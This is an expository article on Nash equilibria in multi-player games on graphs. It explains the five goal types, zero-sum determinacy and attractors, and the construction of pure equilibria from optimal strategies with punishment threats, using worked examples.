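# Nash equilibria in multi-player games on graphs: why they always exist and why their outcomes can be poor

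## Games on graphs and Nash equilibrium

A game on a graph is a mathematical model of an interaction that unfolds over time. The graph consists of vertices (points) and edges (arrows between them). Each vertex belongs to one player. A token starts on one vertex, and whenever it reaches a vertex, the owner chooses an outgoing edge and moves the token along it. This continues forever, producing an infinite path. Each player has a goal for that path, such as visiting a certain vertex or avoiding one. The players' goals may or may not conflict. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

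Games on graphs first appeared in the study of automata and logic and later became important for verifying programs (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023). One of their main uses is controller synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller that keeps a system within its specification whatever its environment does. The simplest version is a zero-sum game between two players, the system and its environment, whose goals are exactly opposite.

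Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025), models a hydroelectric dam as a game on a graph. The vertices stand for water levels and pending decisions. When the water is high, the dam's player either releases some or holds it back. If the player holds it back, an opponent representing the weather and the power grid moves next and may choose rain, which causes a flood. A drought or a sudden demand for electricity could save the dam, but the player cannot count on either, so the only safe strategy is to release water whenever it is high.

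A single opponent is a crude model of most environments. A power grid, for example, has an operator, many consumers and several producers. Brice points out that the producers have their own interests, so a company might run its dam without being asked, just to sell electricity at a competitor's expense. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026) observe in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* that treating every component as an enemy of every other also rules out cooperation between them. Each component can instead be a player with its own goal. Winning against everybody else is then too narrow an idea of success, and it is natural to look for an arrangement that no single player has a reason to leave.

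### Arenas, plays and strategies

An *arena* for n players is a directed graph with a set V of vertices and a set E of edges (ordered pairs of vertices). V is divided into disjoint sets V₁, …, Vₙ, where Vᵢ holds the vertices of player i. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token never gets stuck. A vertex for a situation that is final in practice, such as a flooded valley, has an edge back to itself. Most results concern finite arenas, though *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2024) also treats infinite ones.

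The games are *turn-based*: at each vertex only its owner chooses. A *play* is an infinite path v₀v₁v₂… through the arena, and a *history* is a finite, non-empty beginning of a play. No real system runs for ever, but Brice defends the infinite path by arguing that nobody can put a sensible upper limit on the number of requests a dam will receive over its lifetime, so a promise to meet every request is easier to state without an end date.

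A *strategy* for player i is a function σᵢ that assigns to every history ending in a vertex of player i one of the edges leaving that vertex. It covers even situations that may never arise, and it may depend on the whole past, as in "turn left, unless Player 2 has ever visited b". A strategy is *memoryless*, or *stationary*, if the choice depends only on the current vertex, and *positional* if it is memoryless and involves no randomisation. A positional strategy chooses one edge at each of the player's vertices, so a finite arena has only finitely many of them. *Finite-memory* strategies, which a finite automaton can carry out, are more general than positional strategies but less general than unrestricted ones. Brice notes that a physical computer cannot, in general, reproduce an unrestricted strategy exactly.

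A *strategy profile* σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) contains one strategy per player. If no player randomises, a profile and a starting vertex v₀ determine a single play, the *outcome*, written Out(σ, v₀). The owner of v₀ applies their strategy to the history v₀ to choose v₁, the owner of v₁ applies theirs to the history v₀v₁ to choose v₂, and so on. When all the strategies are positional and the arena is finite, the token eventually revisits a vertex. Every player then repeats their earlier choices, so the play follows the same cycle forever.

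### Five kinds of goal

The five goals considered here are each defined in terms of a player's own target set T of vertices. Four are objectives, which a play either satisfies or does not, and the fifth is a cost.

| Goal | What the play v₀v₁v₂… has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visit T at least once | A robot has to bring a parcel to the depot. |
| Safety | never visit T | A dam must not flood the valley. |
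| Büchi | visit T infinitely often | A server has to keep getting back to an empty queue. |
| Co-Büchi | visit T only finitely often | A network may drop connections while starting up, but the drops must stop for good. |
| Shortest path | visit T as cheaply as possible | A courier has to arrive in as few minutes as possible. |

Safety is the opposite of reachability for the same T, and co-Büchi is the opposite of Büchi. (Some authors, including Alluwaym and colleagues, define safety by the set in which the play must stay, which is equivalent with T replaced by its complement.) A single visit to T satisfies a reachability objective and violates a safety objective, whatever happens later. No finite history decides a Büchi or co-Büchi objective, because only the long run matters. For example, a server that lets its queue overflow for a year still meets its Büchi objective if it behaves perfectly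 afterwards.

For the shortest-path goal, each edge has a weight w, a non-negative whole number that might stand for minutes or money. Let r be the first position at which the play is in T. The player's cost is the sum of the weights up to that point:

cost(v₀v₁v₂…) = w(v₀, v₁) + w(v₁, v₂) + … + w(vᵣ₋₁, vᵣ)

If the play never visits T, the cost is +∞, so arriving very late is still better than not arriving. Nothing after the first visit adds to the cost. *On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2019) uses the special case in which every edge has weight 1, so the cost is the number of steps taken to reach T.

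Main also expresses the four objectives as costs. A play costs a player 0 if it satisfies their objective and 1 otherwise. This notation allows one definition of equilibrium for all five goals.

### The definition of Nash equilibrium

Take a profile σ and a starting vertex v₀. Write (τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for the profile in which player i uses τᵢ instead of σᵢ and everybody else keeps their strategy. The strategy τᵢ is a *profitable deviation* for player i if

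costᵢ(Out((τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), v₀)) < costᵢ(Out(σ, v₀)).

The profile σ is a *Nash equilibrium* from v₀ if no player has a profitable deviation.

The inequality is strict, so a player has no reason to switch to a strategy that does equally well. Only one player changes at a time, so there can be an equilibrium even when two players could both gain by switching together. Each player considers only their own cost.

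When one player deviates, the other players keep their strategies, but their moves may change. A strategy covers every history, including those that arise only after a deviation, so the others can react sharply without changing strategy. In terms of plays, σ is an equilibrium when, for every player i, no play that i could bring about against the others' fixed strategies has a lower cost for i than the outcome of σ. This version is easier to check in examples because it requires a search through plays rather than strategies.

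### A check on three vertices

Brice's thesis contains a game with three vertices, a, b and c, that is small enough to work through completely. Player 1 owns a and may keep the token there or move it to b. Player 2 owns b and may keep it there or move it to c. The only edge from c leads back to c. The token starts at a, and both players have the reachability objective of visiting c.

Each player has two positional strategies, which makes four positional profiles.

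| Player 1 at a | Player 2 at b | Outcome | Reach c? | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | a a a a … | neither | none |
| stay | go to c | a a a a … | neither | Player 1 goes to b |
| go to b | stay | a b b b … | neither | Player 2 goes to c |
| go to b | go to c | a b c c … | both | none |

In the last row, both players already have what they want, so neither can gain by changing strategy. In the third row, the token is at b and Player 2 can get what they want by moving it on. The second row is not an equilibrium because Player 1 could gain by moving the token to b, from where Player 2's strategy takes it to c.

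The profile in the first row is an equilibrium, even though both players lose and both could have won. If Player 1 deviates, the token either stays at a or moves to b, where Player 2's strategy keeps it forever, so it never visits c. If Player 2 deviates, the outcome does not change, because the token never leaves a and Player 2 never gets a turn.

The first two rows have the same outcome, but only one is an equilibrium. They differ in Player 2's intended move at b, a vertex that the token never visits in either case. We cannot tell from a play alone whether the players are in equilibrium, because that also depends on what would have happened elsewhere.

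The four rows do not cover every profile, because strategies may use memory. For example, Player 1 might wait at a for a hundred rounds and then move to b. If Player 2 then goes to c, both win, so the profile is an equilibrium, as is every profile in which the token reaches c. A profile in which the token gets to b and remains there is never an equilibrium, since Player 2 could win by moving to c. The remaining profiles, in which the token stays at a for ever, are equilibria exactly when Player 2's strategy is to stay at b after every possible history. If Player 2 would eventually go to c after some waiting time, Player 1 could wait that long, move to b and win.

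The equilibria change if Player 2 instead has the safety objective of avoiding c and Player 1's objective stays the same. Now the first and third rows are equilibria, because Player 2 is satisfied and Player 1 cannot get past b. The second row fails for the same reason as before, and the fourth fails because Player 2 would rather stay at b.

Suppose instead that both players want to reach c at the lowest cost, with weight 1 on every edge. Going straight there costs each player 2. If Player 2 always goes from b to c, Player 1 does better not to wait at a, since waiting one round raises the cost to 3. But suppose Player 2 goes to c only if Player 1 has waited exactly one round, and otherwise stays at b forever. Player 1's best choice is then to wait one round, at cost 3, because anything else costs +∞. Player 2 cannot get below 3 either, since the token reaches b only after two steps. This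 profile is therefore also an equilibrium, and it relies on Player 2 remembering how long Player 1 waited.

### What Nash's theorem leaves open

Brice traces the idea of such an equilibrium to the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot and the general definition to John Nash. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) considered games in which each player has a finite set of pure strategies and can choose among them at random, with any probabilities. He paired each combination of these mixed strategies with the best replies to it and used a fixed-point theorem to show that some combination is a best reply to itself. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) gave a simpler proof and stated the result as "Every finite game has an equilibrium point."

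Nash's theorem does not settle whether equilibria exist in games on graphs. It applies to games with finitely many strategies, but even on the three-vertex arena Player 1 has infinitely many, since each of the histories a, aa, aaa, … requires its own decision. The equilibrium it provides may also be randomized, whereas the equilibria sought here use no randomness.

The proof does not carry over directly either, because it relies on payoffs that vary continuously with the strategies, and reachability payoffs need not. If Player 1 waits longer and longer before moving to b, and Player 2 always goes on to c, each of the resulting plays reaches c. These plays agree with the play a a a … for longer and longer initial stretches, but that play never reaches c, so the payoff jumps in the limit.

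If players may use only positional strategies, a game on a finite arena is finite and Nash's theorem applies. However, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and this equilibrium rules out only profitable positional deviations. A player with memory might infer from the others' early moves which strategies they had drawn, and profit by deviating.

Turn-based graph games therefore need a separate proof that equilibria exist. Avni and Murra (2026) recall in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* that these games always have an equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, without randomisation. In this respect the result is stronger than Nash's. The proof relies on what a player can force when all the others join against them. The first question about these games is how the proof works and how far it extends beyond the five goals above.

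The second question is whether the equilibrium has a good outcome. Bruyère's lecture slides, *Synthesis of Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, treat this as a separate problem: given requirements on what each player gets, decide whether some equilibrium meets them. Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not settle this. In the three-vertex game, "both stay put" and "both move on" are both Nash equilibria, but only the second gets any player to c.

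## Two-player zero-sum games, where the best result is guaranteed

The three-vertex game has one equilibrium in which both players reach c and another in which neither does. Equilibria cannot differ like this in a two-player *zero-sum game*, where Player 1 wants to minimize a cost that Player 2 wants to maximize, so cost₂ = −cost₁. For example, if Player 1 has the reachability objective for T, Player 2 has the safety objective for T.

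### What a player can secure

A strategy of Player 1 *ensures* a cost x from v₀ if every play that starts at v₀ and follows the strategy costs at most x, whatever Player 2 does. A strategy of Player 2 ensures x if every such play costs at least x. Player 1 looks for the smallest cost they can ensure and Player 2 for the largest:

upper(v₀) = inf over σ₁ of sup over σ₂ of cost₁(Out((σ₁, σ₂), v₀))

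lower(v₀) = sup over σ₂ of inf over σ₁ of cost₁(Out((σ₁, σ₂), v₀))

Here inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the closest bounds when no strategy attains them. In the upper formula, Player 1 commits to a strategy first and Player 2 replies knowing it, while in the lower formula the order is reversed. Replying second is never a disadvantage, so lower(v₀) ≤ upper(v₀). If the two are equal, this number is the *value* of v₀, written val(v₀), and a strategy that ensures it is called *optimal*. A game is *determined* if every vertex has a value.

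With an objective, a win has cost 0 and a loss has cost 1. A winning strategy is one that wins against everything the opponent can do. A vertex has value 0 if Player 1 has a winning strategy from it, and value 1 if Player 2 has one. A player's *winning region* is the set of vertices from which that player has a winning strategy. The two regions cannot overlap, because two winning strategies played against each other would produce a play that both satisfies and violates the objective. Determinacy means that the regions together cover the whole arena.

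Some two-player zero-sum games are not determined, meaning that neither player has a winning strategy. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time and every fixed choice loses to some other choice. Determinacy holds very widely in turn-based games.

### Why one player can always win

The oldest theorem of this kind is Zermelo's. Grädel (2016) states it in *Logic and Games* for every game in which the winner is decided after finitely many moves, and it shows that one of the two players can force a win. Chess also allows draws, so either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw.

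Zermelo's theorem does not cover reachability, because a play can miss T forever without any finite history deciding the winner. Every win for Player 1, however, is settled by a finite history, since a single visit to T is enough. An objective is *open* if every play that satisfies it has a finite history after which the objective is met however the play continues. David Gale and Frank Stewart proved in 1953 that games with open objectives are determined.

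Suppose Player 1 has no winning strategy from v₀. If it is Player 1's turn, no move leads to a position from which they can force a win, since otherwise they would already have a winning strategy. If it is Player 2's turn, at least one move leaves Player 1 without a winning strategy, and Player 2 takes it. Player 1 therefore never has a winning strategy at any point of the play. But if the play satisfied the objective, some finite history would guarantee success, and from then on any strategy of Player 1 would be winning. So the play violates the objective and Player 2 wins. Swapping the players gives the same result for safety.

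The determinacy of shortest-path games follows from this. Main fixes a number α and considers the objective "reach T at a cost of at most α". This objective is open, so for each α one of the players has a winning strategy. The value of v₀ is the smallest α for which Player 1 wins, or +∞ if there is none.

The argument breaks down for Büchi objectives, because no finite history guarantees infinitely many visits to T. Player 2 could keep Player 1 from ever having a winning strategy and still end up with a play that visits T infinitely often. But visiting T infinitely often means visiting it at least n times for every n, and each of these conditions is an open objective. *Borel* sets are the sets that can be built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that all games with Borel objectives are determined, which covers Büchi and co-Büchi.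 Some games are not determined, but Grädel needs the axiom of choice to construct one. He lists all strategies of both players and, for each strategy, sets aside a play that defeats it.

Determinacy does not limit how complicated a winning strategy may be, but very simple strategies are enough for the goals considered here. In reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi games, as Main recalls, each player has a single memoryless strategy that wins from every vertex of their winning region. In shortest-path games, Player 1 has a memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex. Player 2 also has one if the arena is finite, but may have no optimal strategy if it is infinite.

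The shortest-path result requires non-negative weights. Bertrand and colleagues describe a vertex where Player 1 can either go round a loop of weight −1 or leave for the target at cost 0. Player 1 has no optimal strategy there, because going round k times before leaving ensures a cost of −k, so one more loop is always better, but never leaving gives a cost of +∞.

### Computing a winning region

We can calculate the winning regions on a finite arena, such as the one below with six vertices. The numbers in brackets are edge weights, which we ignore until the shortest-path example.

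| Vertex | Owner | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 | to t (4), to e (1) |
| b | Player 2 | to a (1), to t (3) |
| c | Player 1 | to a (5), to b (2) |
| d | Player 2 | to b (1), to e (1) |
| e | Player 1 | to d (1), to e (1) |
| t | Player 2 | to c (1), to d (1) |

Player 1 wants to reach the target t. The algorithm works backwards from t and collects the vertices from which Player 1 can force a visit to t. It starts with the set {t}. In each round it adds every vertex of Player 1 that has at least one edge into the current set, and every vertex of Player 2 whose edges all lead into it. When a round adds nothing, the set is complete and is called the *attractor* of t.

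In round 1, a joins because Player 1 can move from there to t. The vertex b also has an edge to t, but Player 2 owns b and could move to a instead, which is not yet in the set. In round 2, b joins because both of its edges now lead into the set, and c joins because Player 1 can move to a. In round 3, no vertex joins. Although d has an edge to b, Player 2 can avoid the set by moving to e, and Player 1 can only stay at e or move to d. The attractor is therefore {t, a, b, c}.

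The round in which a vertex joins is its *rank*: 0 for t, 1 for a, and 2 for b and c. Player 1 wins by always moving to a vertex of lower rank, from c to a and from a to t. At b, every edge available to Player 2 leads to a lower rank. The rank falls with every move, so the token reaches t within two steps. Ranks matter because, in general, if Player 1 only stayed inside the attractor, the token might circle there forever.

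Player 2 can win the safety objective from every vertex outside the attractor, here {d, e}. All edges from Player 1's vertices outside the attractor stay outside it, since otherwise those vertices would be in the attractor. Each of Player 2's vertices outside has at least one edge that stays outside. Player 2 only has to keep choosing such an edge, which in this arena means moving from d to e. Main observes that any strategy that never leaves the safe region wins, so the safety player does not need to make progress.

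The algorithm needs at most n − 1 rounds on n vertices, since each round but the last adds a vertex. Bertrand and colleagues make it run in time proportional to the number of edges by keeping a counter at each of Player 2's vertices. The counter goes up whenever one of the vertex's successors joins the set, and the vertex joins once the counter equals its number of outgoing edges. This way, the algorithm processes each edge only once.

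### Visiting the target again and again

For a Büchi objective, one visit is not enough. In the arena above, Player 1 can force a visit to t from c, but Player 2 then moves from t to d and the token never comes back. A target vertex is useful to Player 1 only if they can force another visit to a useful target vertex from there.

Finkbeiner's lecture slides give a method for computing which targets meet this circular condition. It starts by treating all target vertices as useful. It then computes the vertices from which Player 1 can force the token to a useful target in one or more steps, and discards any target that is not among them. Discarding one target can make another useless, so the method repeats this calculation until no more targets are discarded.

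Suppose the target set is {t, a}. The first pass removes t, because Player 2 can move from t to d and stay away. The vertex a stays, because Player 1 can move from a to t. In the second pass, the token can go from a to t or e, and Player 2 can prevent it from returning to a from either vertex, so a is removed too and no targets remain. Player 1 can therefore force a visit to the target set from four of the six vertices, but cannot force infinitely many visits from any of them.

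The result changes if Player 1 owns t instead. They can then move from t to c and force another visit from there, so the first pass removes neither target. Player 1 wins the Büchi game from every vertex of the attractor, {t, a, b, c}.

The method is correct because a target remains after i passes exactly when Player 1 can force at least i further visits from it. On a finite arena, the passes eventually stop removing targets. From any remaining target, Player 1 can force another visit to a remaining target, and so can visit targets infinitely often. From a removed target, Player 2 can keep the number of further visits below a fixed limit, so the method also solves the co-Büchi game. It computes at most one attractor per target vertex, plus one more. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) gives the resulting time bound, the number of vertices times the number of edges, and refers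 to a faster algorithm that takes time proportional to the square of the number of vertices.

### The value of a shortest-path game

When Player 1 wants to reach t cheaply, the values satisfy an equation at each vertex v:

- val(v) = 0 if v is in T;
- val(v) = the minimum of w(v, v′) + val(v′) over all successors v′, if Player 1 owns v;
- val(v) = the maximum of w(v, v′) + val(v′) over all successors v′, if Player 2 owns v.

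In the example, d and e have value +∞, because Player 2 can keep the token away from t forever. The other values are:

- val(t) = 0
- val(a) = min(4 + 0, 1 + ∞) = 4
- val(b) = max(1 + 4, 3 + 0) = 5
- val(c) = min(5 + 4, 2 + 5) = 7

At c, the lowest-cost choice differs from the quickest one. Moving to a gets Player 1 to t in two steps at a cost of 9. Moving to b may take three steps but costs at most 7, or only 5 if Player 2 makes the mistake of moving straight from b to t.

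The order of the calculation matters because each value depends on others. Bertrand and colleagues describe a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths in a graph, that settles the vertices from the lowest value to the highest. It settles t first, then a at 4. The edge from b to t would give b a value of only 3, but the algorithm can't settle b yet because Player 2 may have an option with a higher value. Once a is settled, both options at b are known and b gets 5. Finally, c gets 7. Player 2's edge from d to e never receives a finite number, so d and e keep the value +∞.

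The equation may have more than one solution. If the only edge from a vertex x is a loop of weight 0, the equation for x is val(x) = 0 + val(x), which every number satisfies. The true value is +∞, because the token never reaches the target. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the values are always the greatest solution.

### Every equilibrium gives the value

Let (σ₁, σ₂) be a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game from v₀, and let x be Player 1's cost in its outcome. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating, so for every strategy τ₁

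cost₁(Out((τ₁, σ₂), v₀)) ≥ x.

In other words, σ₂ ensures x for Player 2, and so lower(v₀) ≥ x. Player 2 cannot gain by deviating either, so for every strategy τ₂

cost₂(Out((σ₁, τ₂), v₀)) ≥ −x.

Because cost₂ = −cost₁, this is the same as

cost₁(Out((σ₁, τ₂), v₀)) ≤ x.

So σ₁ ensures x for Player 1, and upper(v₀) ≤ x. Therefore x ≤ lower(v₀) ≤ upper(v₀) ≤ x. These numbers are all equal, so x is the value and both strategies are optimal.

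Conversely, any pair (σ₁, σ₂) of optimal strategies is an equilibrium. Since σ₁ guarantees a cost of at most val(v₀) and σ₂ guarantees a cost of at least val(v₀), the outcome costs exactly val(v₀), and neither player can do better by deviating alone. The equilibria of a zero-sum game are therefore exactly the pairs of optimal strategies. This makes equilibrium strategies interchangeable. If (σ₁, σ₂) and (σ₁′, σ₂′) are equilibria, so are (σ₁, σ₂′) and (σ₁′, σ₂), since all four strategies are optimal.

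For example, in the version of the three-vertex game where Player 2 wants to avoid c, the equilibria lead to different plays, but Player 1 loses in all of them.

The players therefore do not have to agree on an equilibrium or guess which one the other has in mind, and no equilibrium is better than another for either of them. Each can calculate their value beforehand, choose any optimal strategy and be sure of a result at least that good. Player 1 could even announce the strategy "from c go to b, from a go to t" before the game begins and would still pay no more than 7 from c.

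The guaranteed result may still be bad. From d, Player 1's value is +∞, so Player 1 never reaches t in any equilibrium. The theorem does rule out a bad equilibrium existing alongside a better one.

### The step that needs opposite goals

The proof uses cost₂ = −cost₁ only once, to turn a statement about Player 2's cost into one about Player 1's. Without this equality, we know only that Player 2 cannot lower their own cost by deviating, not how a deviation would affect Player 1's cost. Player 1's equilibrium strategy may then guarantee very little, and may work well only because Player 2 happens to cooperate.

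The other half of the proof still works. Player 1 has no profitable deviation, so σ₂ keeps Player 1's cost at x or above. Therefore x is at most Player 1's value in the zero-sum game where Player 2 only tries to maximize Player 1's cost. The same is true with the players swapped. With more players, each one plays against a coalition of all the others, and the general existence proof uses these coalition games. Each player therefore does at least as well in equilibrium as they could against a hostile opponent, and may do better, but different equilibria may give different results.

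In the original three-vertex game, neither player alone can force a visit to c, so the value for each is a loss. In one equilibrium both players get this value, and in the other both win. Bruyère's *Nash Equilibria and Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Reachability Games* has a similar example with costs. One equilibrium costs the players 5 and +∞, and another costs them 4 each, which is better for both.

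Interchangeability fails as well. In a shortest-path game of Main's, Player 1 can move directly to a target shared by both players, at a cost of 3 to each, or to a vertex controlled by Player 2. From that vertex, Player 2 chooses between a target for Player 1 only, which gives Player 1 a total cost of 2, and a dead end from which Player 1 never reaches a target. There are two equilibria. In the first, Player 1 moves directly to the shared target because Player 2 would otherwise choose the dead end, and the costs are 3 and 3. In the second, Player 1 moves to Player 2's vertex and Player 2 chooses Player 1's target, so the costs are 2 and +∞. If Player 1 plays as in the first equilibrium and Player 2 as in the second, Player 1 has a cost of 3 but could have had 2. If Player 1 plays as in the second and Player 2 as in the first, Player 1 ends up in the dead end but could have had a cost of 3.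 Neither combination is an equilibrium.

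## Why a Nash equilibrium always exists

When several players have unrelated goals, optimal strategies no longer automatically form an equilibrium. Each player can still calculate what they could secure if all the others joined forces against them, and the existence proof uses this amount to deter deviations. The players settle on one path, and if anyone leaves it, the others join forces against that player, who can then expect no more than that amount.

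### Optimal strategies plus threats

The *coalition game* of player i is a two-player zero-sum game on the same arena. Player i keeps their vertices and their goal. A single opponent, the coalition, owns all the other vertices and tries only to make player i's result as bad as possible, ignoring the other players' goals. The value of a vertex v in this game is denoted valᵢ(v) and, if the goal is an objective, player i's winning region is denoted Wᵢ.

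On a finite arena, the results on zero-sum games apply to all five goals, so every vertex has a value and player i has a memoryless strategy σᵢ that is optimal from every vertex. The coalition also has such a strategy, τ₋ᵢ. Since each vertex has one owner, τ₋ᵢ divides into one memoryless strategy for each member of the coalition.

If the players use σ₁, …, σₙ from the starting vertex v₀, they produce a play π = v₀v₁v₂…. We change each strategy so that it prescribes the same moves along π but reacts if somebody leaves π. Suppose the token follows π to vₖ and then player j, who owns vₖ, moves it somewhere other than vₖ₊₁. From then on, every other player follows their part of τ₋ⱼ. Player j's own strategy can prescribe anything after that move, such as continuing with σⱼ.

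Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe (2012), in *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria*, use a *punishment function* to record which player first left the play π. Its value is "nobody" as long as the history is a beginning of π, changes to j when player j leaves π, and never changes after that. The players therefore punish only the first deviator. If one of the punishers also deviates, nobody reacts, and nobody needs to, because the definition of Nash equilibrium considers only one player changing strategy at a time.

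The σᵢ alone may not form an equilibrium. In Main's shortest-path game from the last section, Player 1 can go directly to the shared target at a cost of 3, or move to a vertex where Player 2 chooses between Player 1's private target and a dead end. In Player 1's coalition game, Player 2 would choose the dead end, so the direct route is optimal. Player 2 cannot reach their own target from that vertex, so both moves there are optimal for them. If Player 2 would move to Player 1's private target, Player 1 can deviate from the direct route and reduce their cost to 2. If Player 2 instead threatens to choose the dead end, Player 1 cannot gain by deviating.

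### Why no deviation pays

Suppose player j leaves π at vₖ. The new play matches π up to vₖ. From there, the others follow τ₋ⱼ, so j gets valⱼ(vₖ) or worse. On π, j follows σⱼ, which guarantees valⱼ(vₖ) or better from vₖ whatever the others do. The deviation therefore does not improve j's outcome from vₖ onward. How this carries over to the whole play depends on the goal.

Suppose player j has a Büchi objective and loses on π. Then π contains no vertex of Wⱼ, since σⱼ would have won from there. By determinacy, the coalition wins from vₖ, so the token visits T only finitely often after the deviation. The part of the play before vₖ adds only finitely many visits, so player j still loses. For a co-Büchi objective, the coalition makes the token visit T infinitely often after the deviation, so player j loses regardless of the earlier moves.

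*Reachability.* If π visits player j's target T, player j has won and cannot gain by deviating. Otherwise, π again contains no vertex of Wⱼ. The history up to vₖ contains no vertex of T, and after the deviation the coalition keeps the token away from T forever.

*Safety.* A player j with a safety objective loses at the first visit to T, say at vᵣ. No vertex before vᵣ can belong to Wⱼ, because σⱼ would have kept the token out of T from there. The coalition can therefore force a visit to T if player j deviates before vᵣ. Player j gains nothing by deviating at vᵣ or later, having already lost. Unlike in the previous cases, π may pass through Wⱼ after vᵣ, because player j may be able to avoid T from a later vertex despite having already lost.

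*Shortest path.* Let π′ be the play after a deviation at vₖ, before π has reached player j's target. Write w(v₀…vₖ) for the weight of the path up to vₖ. Then

costⱼ(π′) ≥ w(v₀…vₖ) + valⱼ(vₖ) ≥ w(v₀…vₖ) + costⱼ(vₖvₖ₊₁…) = costⱼ(π).

The first inequality holds because τ₋ⱼ ensures the value, and the second because σⱼ does. After the first visit to the target, player j's cost is fixed. If π never reaches the target, the remaining cost is +∞ at every vertex, so every value along π is +∞. On a finite arena, the coalition can then keep the token away from the target forever.

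The six-vertex arena from the last section illustrates these inequalities. Player 1 still wants to minimize the cost of reaching t, and Player 2 now wants to minimize the cost of reaching e. The game starts at c. Player 1's optimal strategy moves from c to b, and Player 2's optimal strategy moves from b to t, then to d and then to e.

| Vertex on the play | Player 1: remaining cost | Player 1: value | Player 2: remaining cost | Player 2: value |
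|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| b | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| d | already arrived | – | 1 | 1 |
| e | already arrived | – | 0 | 0 |

The remaining cost never exceeds the value. Player 1's cost is 5 although the value of c is 7, because the value assumes a hostile Player 2 who would move from b to a, whereas this Player 2 has their own reason to go to t. Player 1 owns a and deters Player 2 from moving there by threatening to continue to t, which would bring Player 2's total to 9. Without that threat, Player 2 might move to a, because the edge from a to e costs only 1 and their total would be 4 instead of 7.

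Each of these checks involves only the deviating player's goal, so the players can have different kinds of goals. In a shortest-path game, each player can also have their own edge weights.

### Optimal along the whole play

The proof needs σⱼ to be optimal from every vertex on π, not only from v₀, and an early version overlooked this. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Marcin Jurdziński argued in *On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2004) that any profile of optimal strategies becomes an equilibrium with the same result once the players add threats. Ummels gives a counterexample with two decisions in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2010). At v₀, Player 1 can end the game, in which case both players lose, or move to v₁, where Player 2 chooses between an ending in which only Player 1 wins and one in which both win.

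In Player 2's coalition game, Player 1 would end the game immediately, so the value of v₀ for Player 2 is a loss. Every strategy of Player 2 is therefore optimal from v₀, even one that chooses to lose at v₁, where Player 2 could win. Player 1's optimal strategy is to move to v₁. If Player 2 then chooses to lose, only Player 1 wins. No threat can make this outcome stable, because Player 2 makes the last decision and could choose to win instead.

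In the example, the token reaches a vertex in Player 2's winning region only because Player 1 moves it there for their own benefit. Player 2's strategy must then win from there. A memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex always does so, which is why the construction starts from such strategies. With this correction, Ummels obtains equilibria without randomisation for all Borel objectives, even on infinite arenas. On finite arenas, the method also works when chance moves the token at some vertices, if the objectives depend only on the long run, as Büchi objectives do.

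### One condition for many goals

The four arguments above have the same structure, and Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe combine them into one theorem about finite arenas. They require that after any history h, a player's cost for the whole play be a linear function of the cost for the rest, ρ:

cost(hρ) = a + b · cost(ρ), with b ≥ 0.

The numbers a and b may depend on h but not on how the play continues. For a Büchi objective, a = 0 and b = 1, because the history is irrelevant. For the shortest-path goal, a is the weight of the path so far and b = 1 until the first visit to the target, after which b = 0. For a safety objective with costs 0 and 1, a = 0 and b = 1 until the first visit to T, and then a = 1 and b = 0. Whenever b = 0, the player's result is already settled.

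The second condition is that both sides have optimal strategies in every coalition game. Then for every deviation at vₖ,

costⱼ(π′) ≥ a + b · valⱼ(vₖ) ≥ costⱼ(π).

The theorem also covers goals beyond the five considered here, such as keeping the average weight per step low or minimising a sum in which later weights count for less. One player could try to reach a depot quickly while another tries to keep long-run energy use down.

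The strategies are also fairly simple. The σᵢ are memoryless, so on a finite arena π enters a cycle after at most |V| steps, where |V| is the number of vertices. Each player has to remember the current position on this path until somebody leaves it, and after that whom to punish. Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe show that |V| + n memory states are enough for n players. Each player has one memoryless strategy to follow while everybody complies and n − 1 for punishing, one for each opponent.

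Main found that some deviations need no punishment, because the other players can continue towards the next target if the path is still open. A player then needs to remember only which part of the path the token is on and which of the losing players moved last. If the token leaves that part of the path, the others punish the losing player who moved last. This way, n² memory states are enough in reachability games and n² + 2n in safety and shortest-path games, however large the arena is. No such bound exists for Büchi and co-Büchi games. In one family of two-player games, any equilibrium in which the second player wins needs memory that grows with the arena.

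### Shortest paths on infinite arenas

The proof for the four win/lose objectives works unchanged on infinite arenas, because each side still has a memoryless strategy that wins from everywhere in its winning region. In shortest-path games, however, the coalition may have no optimal strategy to threaten with.

Main gives an example in which every edge has weight 1. Player 1 wants to reach t and owns the vertices u₁, u₂, u₃, …, which form an infinite line. From uₘ, Player 1 can move the token along the line and reach t after m steps. Player 1 can also move from any uₘ to a vertex x, where Player 2 can send the token to any vertex on the line. At another vertex, s, Player 1 can either wait or move to x.

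The value of uₘ is m. If Player 2 sends the token from x to uₘ, Player 1's cost is m + 1. Player 2 can make m arbitrarily large, so the value of x is +∞. However, no strategy ensures +∞ from x, because Player 2 has to choose some uₘ, and from there Player 1 can reach t at a finite cost. Player 2 also has no memoryless strategy that ensures the value from every uₘ. For example, if Player 2 always moves from x to u₅, Player 1 can get from u₈ to t through x at a cost of 7, although the value of u₈ is 8.

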